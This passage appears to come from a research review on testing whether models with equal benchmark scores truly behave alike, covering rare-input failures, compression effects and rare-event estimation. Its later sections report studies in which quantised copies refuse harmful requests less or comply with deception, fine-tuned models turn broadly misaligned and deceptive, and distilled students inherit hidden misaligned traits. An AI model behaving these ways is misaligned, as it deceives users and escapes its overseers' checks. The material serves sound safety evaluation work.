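For independently trained models, the analyst would first have to match neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Reordering or rescaling the neurons would still not matter, but rotating them would mix their separate roles, so CKA and other measures that ignore rotation would miss differences in what individual neurons do. Two models' neurons can also be easy to describe and still do different things. Every unit in the XOR networks has a simple description, but A's units detect which input is larger, while B's count the ones and detect whether both inputs are 1.

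The number of neurons to compare also grows with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons in total.

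## Testing inputs the benchmark rarely or never samples

If two models give different answers on only a fraction f of the inputs a benchmark represents, their accuracies across all those inputs differ by at most f. A serious change that affects only rare inputs therefore changes the score very little. Suppose a compressed copy of a model gives the same answers as the original except on questions about drug doses, which make up one input in 1,000. Even if the copy gets all of them wrong, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

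That is less than the sampling error of most benchmarks. For accuracy a and n items, the standard error of a score is √(a(1 − a)/n), or 0.4 points for 10,000 items at 80% accuracy. Comparing the two models item by item avoids this problem, but only if the benchmark contains the affected inputs. The 10,000 items would include about ten questions on drug doses. If only one input in 100,000 were affected, the benchmark would have a 90% chance of containing none.

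Sampling error also explains many small gaps between models trained in the same way. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on one language task. Across runs, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar items. For the larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the spread reflected real differences between the runs.

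### Diagnostic sets

A diagnostic set contains inputs on which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) used one to compare 100 copies of BERT. They fine-tuned each copy on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and in the order of the training examples.

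On the usual test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of items on average. The diagnostic set, HANS, includes sentence pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for example, doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. A model that answers "implied" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first gets these wrong. Accuracy on the swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

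HANS has six main categories, and the models performed fairly consistently on five of them, so a general collection of unusual sentences might have missed the difference. The difference is also detectable in the models' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that grouped the 100 models by whether a path of well-performing weights connects them. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their performance on the word-overlap items.

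D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. The data don't determine which rule a model learns, so runs that differ only in their random seed can fail in different ways. Misleading training data, by contrast, tend to make every run fail in the same way. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around the suspicious moles in the training photographs, every run will tend to rely on the ink and fail without it.

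D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times with different random seeds, and fine-tuned a larger one, BiT, 30 times. They tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

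| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If errors on the 50,000 pixelated images fell at random, accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points at most, so the ResNet-50 runs really did differ in how well they handled pixelation. A run's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

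Models with equal accuracy can also disagree on shifted inputs. The ResNet-50 runs had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but two runs gave different labels to 51% of its images on average, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Part of the increase comes from the lower accuracy on ObjectNet, since two models that are both wrong can choose different wrong labels.

The problem also appeared in a clinical system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times and tested the resulting models on images from five types of camera, one of which was absent from the training data. Performance varied more between models on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set, and the camera's smaller sample of 287 images would not fully explain the difference. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras,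 but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed on the fifth. The evidence was weaker for a system that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied between runs for several skin types, but sampling noise could explain the variation for all but one.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to build such tests:

- Split an existing test set into groups, such as skin types or camera models, and score each group separately.
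- Collect or create inputs under changed conditions, such as blurred photographs.
- Change one detail of an input and check whether the output changes as it should.

The last method can reveal sensitivity to details that shouldn't matter. In an experiment covered by Rezaee's review, Fatemi and colleagues changed only how the text described a graph, keeping the model, task and graph the same. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the task. A benchmark with one fixed wording won't detect a difference in how the candidate and reference models respond to such rewording.

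Santos and colleagues show that two models' agreement rates on real data and on evenly sampled inputs differ by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. The same argument works for any two distributions. If two models agree on 98% of benchmark items, and the total variation distance between the benchmark and a new setting is 0.3, their agreement in the new setting could be as low as 68%. This is a worst case, and the total variation distance between two collections of text is hard to estimate.

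Sampling inputs evenly doesn't replace choosing relevant ones. In one of Santos and colleagues' examples, two classifiers agreed on 95% of evenly sampled inputs, but their accuracies on the test set differed by 12 percentage points. The classifiers disagreed only in narrow bands of the input space, which contained many of the test items.

### What compressed networks lose

Compressing a model can reduce its accuracy mainly on a few kinds of input. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each of several levels of pruning and also tested three kinds of quantisation. They checked whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

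| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.5% | 119 |

The significance threshold was 5%, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance. That makes the 16-bit result weak evidence of an uneven effect, but the evidence from heavy pruning is strong. With half the weights removed, overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points, yet 170 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Among these, the average loss was far larger than the average gain. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to corrupted images than unpruned ones, especially at high levels of pruning.

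Hooker and colleagues trained each pruned network from a new random start, so their results describe what pruning tends to do. A developer with one pruned network would have to test that network.

### Near-equal scores among current models

Current language models with similar overall scores can also have opposite strengths. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

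Epoch also gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to its staff. These tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, which many benchmarks don't test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on such tasks. None met Epoch's standard for its staff, including the two at the top of the index, so a leading index score doesn't show that a model can do this work well enough.

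A model can also rank first overall but be weak in one field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but considered it bad at software engineering. Buyers choosing between models learn most from tasks taken from their own work.

Equally accurate networks sometimes learn the same solution. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers from different random seeds on elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory. The task was to classify each curve's rank, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, as 0 or 1. Pairs of networks agreed on 99.2% of the test curves on average, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%. In the most typical network, Konda found neurons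 that weight the input numbers almost exactly as a known formula for estimating the rank does. Konda also checked the other networks and found the same broad structure.

The networks were about 99.1% accurate, so they would have agreed on 98.2% of the curves even if their errors were independent. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.55, so the networks shared only some of their mistakes. Konda also measured agreement only on the ordinary test set. The typical network was still 98.9% accurate on curves with no close relative in the training data, which is some evidence that it had learned a general rule.

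The weights of these networks, which had different random starts, showed no sign of the agreement. Accuracy averaged 44% at the worst point on a straight line from one network's weights to another's.

### Rates too low to measure by random sampling

For a rare behaviour, even a long test without a single failure leaves a wide range of possible rates. If a model fails with probability p on each request, the chance of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

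p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model has no failures in 14,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 4,700. At ten million requests a day, a failure rate that high would mean about 2,100 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure, drawn from the same kinds of requests that users will send.

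Comparing two low rates is harder still. Suppose the reference model fails on 1 request in 100,000 and the candidate on 2 in 100,000. If each model is tested on 10,000 requests, there is a 74% chance that neither fails. The tester needs about 2.4 million responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the candidate's rate is only 20% higher than the reference's, the number rises to about 43 million.

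A person or an automated judge must also check all those responses. If real failures occur once in 100,000 responses and an automated judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

Models that tie on an ordinary test can differ in their rare behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When the models gave one response per request, always choosing the top-ranked token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. The researchers then sampled 10,000 random responses to each request. Llama produced at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

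These percentages depend heavily on the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even if none were harmful. The actual judge was probably more accurate, because it flagged responses to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. The percentages also don't give the average rate of harmful responses, since a request counts once whether it produced one harmful response or thousands.

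### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare event common during the test, then corrects for the oversampling. Let p be the real distribution of inputs.

1. Choose another distribution q under which the event happens often.
2. Draw inputs from q and run the model on them.
3. For each input x that produces the event, record the weight p(x)/q(x). For every other input, record 0.
4. Average the recorded numbers.

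For example, suppose a model fails whenever a request contains a word that occurs in 1 request in 100,000. The tester draws requests so that 1 in 10 contains the word, and gives each failure a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/10) = 1/10,000. A sample of 1,000 requests produces about 100 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/10,000)/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million requests to produce 100 failures.

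In real models the tester doesn't know the trigger and has to search for it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating the probability that a transformer ranks a particular token first in its output. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and the inputs were random sequences of tokens, such as fragments of code or Spanish words. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

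Two of the methods used importance sampling. Both calculated which changes to the input would most increase the target token's score, and favoured inputs with those changes. The method that treated each input position separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that accounted for combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones.

Another method used random inputs instead of searching for particular ones. It recorded the model's final activation on each input and split each activation into two parts that were uncorrelated across inputs. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning n real activations into n² artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target token. This is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, and both methods beat random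 sampling.

Importance sampling fails when the search finds no input that produces the event, because the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of fixed length. We can estimate the probability of a chosen code by treating the output as random, even though we can't feasibly find an input that gives it. Their experiments covered only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently, while the failures that matter usually involve whole responses or sequences of actions.

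Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searches often failed on the same test. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling estimates were often exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates, whereas Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester could not do in practice. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

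The new method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, so one in a million might become six steps of one in ten. It starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives the estimate. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. When errors in either direction counted about equally, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate.

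An estimate of zero for both models is weak evidence that their rates match, because both searches may have missed triggers. Bias in the estimates cancels out only if it affects both models equally, and a method can find triggers more easily in one model than in the other.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full responses instead of inputs. For a given request, they sampled responses from a version of the model altered to produce harmful responses more often. They then weighted each harmful response by the probability the original model gave it, divided by the probability the altered version gave it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

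This works only if the altered version produces the same kinds of harmful response as the original. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording therefore provides little information about the others, so a tester comparing two models needs many wordings of each request.

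### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A tester can also study how risk grows with the number of requests and extend the trend. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These estimates are informative even when every sampled response is harmless. A request with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion, though a single response to either would probably look fine.

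Let p be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that ln(−ln p) falls roughly in a straight line as ln n increases. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extended it to larger n. Suppose 1 request in 100 has a probability above 0.0001 and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when n increases tenfold. On a straight line, it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 5.2 and then 3.9. The forecast is therefore that 1 request in 10,000 has a probability above about 0.006 and 1 in 100,000 has a probability above about 0.02.

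In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

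An error of up to tenfold is acceptable for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but too large to show that two models have the same risk. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests the model receives in use. If the candidate model fails on a type of request missing from the test, its ten riskiest test requests may not show any sign of the failure. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which requests are in the test and that a small test may miss extreme cases.

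### Searching for disagreement

When replacing one model with another, a tester can be more efficient by looking for inputs on which their outputs differ than by measuring each model's failure rate. The tester runs both models on many unlabelled requests and has people review only the ones on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 0.1% of a million requests, reviewers read 1,000 cases instead of a million.

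The disagreement rate also limits how much the models can differ in any other behaviour. If their outputs differ on at most a share d of requests, the rate of any behaviour, including one that nobody has thought to test for, differs by at most d. By the rule of three, a million randomly chosen requests without a disagreement put d below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. This limit is most useful for classifiers and for changes that should have no effect, such as a move to new hardware. Two language models rarely write exactly the same long response, so the tester must first decide which differences count, and the limit then covers only behaviours that depend on those differences.

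Hooker and colleagues used a version of this to compare groups of networks. They flagged an image if the most common label among the 30 compressed networks differed from the most common label among the 30 originals, a test that doesn't require correct labels. When the compressed networks had 90% of their weights removed, they flagged 10.3% of the ImageNet test images. The original networks were right on only 40% of a sample of the flagged images, compared with 77% of all images, so the method found difficult cases.

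Many of the flagged images were poor evidence of harm, however. In one study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the flagged images and 9% of the others. About 59% of the flagged images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the rest. Hooker and colleagues also flagged 2,019 images for the 16-bit networks, which were about as accurate as the originals. Part of the disagreement may therefore be ordinary variation in borderline cases, and reviewers still have to decide which disagreements matter.

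A tester can also create inputs rather than wait for them to occur. Networks A and B give the same outputs on the four XOR items, but they disagree on half of all inputs with values between 0 and 1 if 0.5 is the cut-off between the two answers. At (0.4, 0.3), A outputs 0.1 and B outputs 0.7. Repeatedly changing the input in the direction that widens this gap leads to (0.5, 0.5), where A outputs 0 and B outputs 1.

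For language models, the search has to replace whole tokens, as Wu and Hilton's methods do. Their definition of a rare event covers any yes-or-no property of a model's output, and it extends naturally to whether two models' outputs differ. Importance sampling could then be used to estimate how often disagreements occur from those the search finds. Without that correction, the number found depends on how hard the tester searched.

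Searching for inputs on which two models disagree can't reveal failures they share, so it tests whether the candidate matches the reference, not whether either is safe. Finding no disagreement is also weaker evidence after a targeted search than after random sampling, because the search puts no upper bound on the disagreement rate and may have missed the inputs on which the models differ. Querying alone cannot uncover some deliberately planted behaviours.

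## Comparing values and safety behaviour

Language models acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. Later training teaches them to refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty and avoid stereotypes. Capability benchmarks mainly test that knowledge, so a compressed, fine-tuned or distilled model can keep its scores while its refusals, honesty, biases or priorities change.

### Refusals after quantisation

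Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether good text quality can justify skipping a safety test. The study covered six open models with up to about 7 billion weights, each at its highest available precision, and 45 lower-precision copies of them. The quality measures included BERTScore, which rates how closely a response resembles a reference text. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks (messages written to get round a model's safety training).

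Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality was at most 2 points below the original's and its refusal rate was at least 10 points lower. Nine copies met this definition:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
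| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

GPTQ and AWQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to determine how to round the weights. They produced seven of the nine cases from only 11 copies. Q3_K_S and Q2_K are roughly 3-bit and 2-bit formats for running models on personal computers. A tenth copy, the 2-bit Mistral, narrowly failed to meet the definition because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

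A stricter quality threshold wouldn't fix the problem. Kadadekar checked 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, quality and safety rose and fell together across the copies of some models but moved in opposite directions for others. Each model had only a few copies, so some of these directions may be due to chance.

A change in how refusals begin was a better warning. Copies that refused less also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways. An index built from four features of the refusals' wording flagged all ten problem copies and rated 23 of the 45 copies as low risk. Kadadekar calibrated the index on the same copies, so it needs to be recalibrated before it is used elsewhere.

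The models were small, and the safety tests used only single messages in English. An automated judge labelled the responses. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with it on 89.9% of 11,470 items and left all ten cases in the same category, but two language models can make the same mistakes. BERTScore measures resemblance to a reference text, not benchmark accuracy. The study is therefore strong evidence against using text quality as a safety check, but only indirect evidence about models with equal accuracy.

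### The same refusal direction with different refusals

In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. An analyst can estimate it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Kadadekar compared this direction in the 11 GPTQ and AWQ copies with the direction in the originals. The cosine similarity was above 0.97 (an angle of less than about 14 degrees) in every copy, including the seven whose refusal rates had fallen by 12 to 68 points.

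Two models can have the same refusal direction but differ in how far a given request moves the activations along it, or in how far the activations must move before the head produces a refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the activations reach 5 units along the direction, and dangerous requests usually move them to 6. If the same requests usually move them only to 4 in a compressed copy with the same threshold, the copy will comply with most of those requests, even though the direction is the same.

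Measuring the distance helps less than this example suggests. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found no significant correlation between how far activations moved along the refusal direction and how the model behaved, across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Activations in a 4-bit copy moved less far than in the original, and the copy was more easily led into harmful replies. But several other altered versions showed nearly as large a drop in distance without becoming more compliant.

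### New stereotypes

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. These questions don't give enough information to identify the person being asked about, so the correct answer is always "unknown". Each version of each model answered every question five times. Rath and Maliakkal counted a question as newly biased if the 16-bit original never chose the stereotyped answer and the quantised copy chose it at least once.

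| Model | Newly biased at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

The percentages are shares of the questions on which the original showed no bias. At 3 bits, bias appeared on 6–21% of these questions, but perplexity also rose sharply, so a quality check would have caught the problem. The 4-bit Mistral is a better example of a hidden change, since its perplexity rose by only 2.8%.

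Some questions appear newly biased only by chance. A model that chooses the stereotype 5% of the time has a 77% chance of avoiding it in five tries and a 23% chance of choosing it at least once in the next five. The 8-bit results suggest that such luck affects fewer than 1% of the questions. As precision fell from 16 to 3 bits, stereotyped answers also rose overall, from 17.5% to 24.2%, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

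Milder quantisation doesn't seem to push bias in one direction. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 copies of ten models, all quantised to 4 or 8 bits, on 13 datasets. Up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased even when the overall score did not change significantly, and significant changes were as likely to reduce bias as to increase it. Within a single model, bias could rise by up to 18.6% for some social groups while falling by 14.1% for others. As with other answer flips, most changes in response occurred where the original model was uncertain. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

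### Rounding error compared with random error

Changes in refusal could come from the particular errors that quantisation introduces or from any disturbance of the same size. Kaya tested this in November 2026 on three chat models with 3–4 billion weights. If W is a matrix of weights and E is the rounding error from 4-bit quantisation, the quantised copy uses W + E. Kaya compared it with models that used:

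- W plus the same errors in shuffled order
- W plus random noise of the same size
- W − E, which reverses every error
- W + ½E and W + 2E

Quantisation made one model more likely to comply with harmful requests and another less likely. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. On 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied start, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant change.

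On average, the shuffled and random errors changed compliance by +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. Reversing the real error gave estimates in the opposite direction, and the effect grew roughly in proportion to the size of the error. Errors of this size therefore do not generally weaken refusal, and the result depends on the specific rounding errors. However, individual shuffled or random errors changed Llama's compliance by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

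The 4-bit copy of Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. With half the rounding error, compliance with jailbreaks still fell by 5.8 points, while the model's loss rose by 0.005 per token, an increase that a perplexity check would probably miss.

Kaya also used 8-bit copies to see how much labels change when nothing important has changed. The judge's label changed on 3–10% of the requests with a supplied start, although no model's overall rate shifted significantly. A few changed labels are therefore weak evidence that a copy is less safe. The size of the effect also depended on who did the labelling. Qwen's shift was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels and 6.2 points by the automated judge's.

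### Formats, languages and types of test

Some formats change safety behaviour very little. In Kadadekar's data, formats from 8 bits down to Q4_K_M (about 5 bits per weight) changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, based on the judge's labels. Kaya found no significant shift with Q4_K_M in the two models that ordinary 4-bit rounding had changed.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7–8 billion weights. FP8 and LLM.int8(), two 8-bit methods that adjust to the activations while the model runs, changed no safety score by more than 3.6 points. A developer using these formats has reason to expect similar, though not identical, behaviour.

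Al Hakim and colleagues also show that an English test can miss a loss of safety in other languages. In English, the original Qwen-2.5-7B gave safe responses to 87.1% of harmful requests, and its GPTQ-quantized copy to 87.0%. In Korean, the share was 81.3% for the original and 74.5% for the copy, and in Arabic it was 81.4% and 72.3%.

The format of the test matters too. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave Qwen3-4B both multiple-choice questions and tasks that required a written response. On the multiple-choice tests, 4-bit quantisation lowered general and ethical accuracy by similar amounts. On the written tasks, the results diverged:

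| Written task | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Handling ordinary user requests | 66.0% | 57.7% |
| Complying with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Complying with unsafe requests | 14.7% | 19.0% |

Checking only instruction-following would have missed an 11-point rise in deception. But scores on ordinary user requests also fell, so capability had not held up everywhere. Each test used 300 items, and Agnihotri and colleagues reported no confidence intervals. The rise in deception is larger than sampling error would normally produce, but the rise in unsafe compliance is not.

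Measured compliance can also rise because the model is broken. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit quantisation raised compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of the responses were so repetitive that they were incoherent.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change behaviour far outside the task it was meant to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for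 a security class, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter.

Ordinary capability scores give little warning. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

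shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

For example, a rise from 10% to 37% is a shift of 0.27/0.90 = 0.30. The table compares the average shift with the change in capability, averaged over three tests (science questions, school mathematics and instruction-following).

| Model | Capability (points) | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | 0.565 | 0.641 |
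| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Gemma-3-12B became slightly more capable on average, but its behaviour became clearly worse. Training on aligned answers to the same prompts had almost no effect on behaviour, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the decline. The two newest models changed least. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed less because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design untouched.

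A single safety score can hide differences between models, just as a single accuracy score can. Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions used by Betley and colleagues, and 1,317 pairs of models had identical scores. In the typical pair, the two models' shifts in at least one of the eight behaviours differed by 0.28, about four times what resampling the test items would produce. Across the eight models trained on insecure code, the average score on those questions was zero, but the average shift in discrimination was 0.18.

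These results come from one training run per combination. Coherence also fell in every model, by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B, and the scores cover only the coherent responses.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model by training it on risky financial advice, but found that the effect depends on superficial properties of the data. At first, a few dozen examples of good advice seemed to restore the model and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers equalised the lengths, bad training could misalign the model again. They also ran a standard jailbreak test and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The model was giving harmful answers to harmless requests, but its responses to harmful requests had barely changed, so a refusal test alone would have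 missed the problem.

### Subliminal learning

A distilled student can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). The experiment has four steps, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also sets out:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
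2. Have the teacher produce unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and remove anything that refers to the trait.
3. Fine-tune a student on the data.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

In the original experiment, the student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. When training on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned, a student trained on the teacher's filtered numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of questions.

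Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Near the shared starting point, a change in weights alters the outputs by J times that change, where J is the matrix of the outputs' sensitivities to each weight. The teacher's outputs on the lists of numbers therefore differ from the student's by Jδ. One small step of gradient descent that brings the student closer to those outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

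δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore cannot move against the teacher's change, and it moves partly along it if the outputs differ at all, whatever the data are about. If the two models start from different weights, δ has no particular meaning for the student and the argument no longer applies.

Later experiments mostly agree with this but show some transfer between unrelated models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and measured how much it rose in those runs.

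| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
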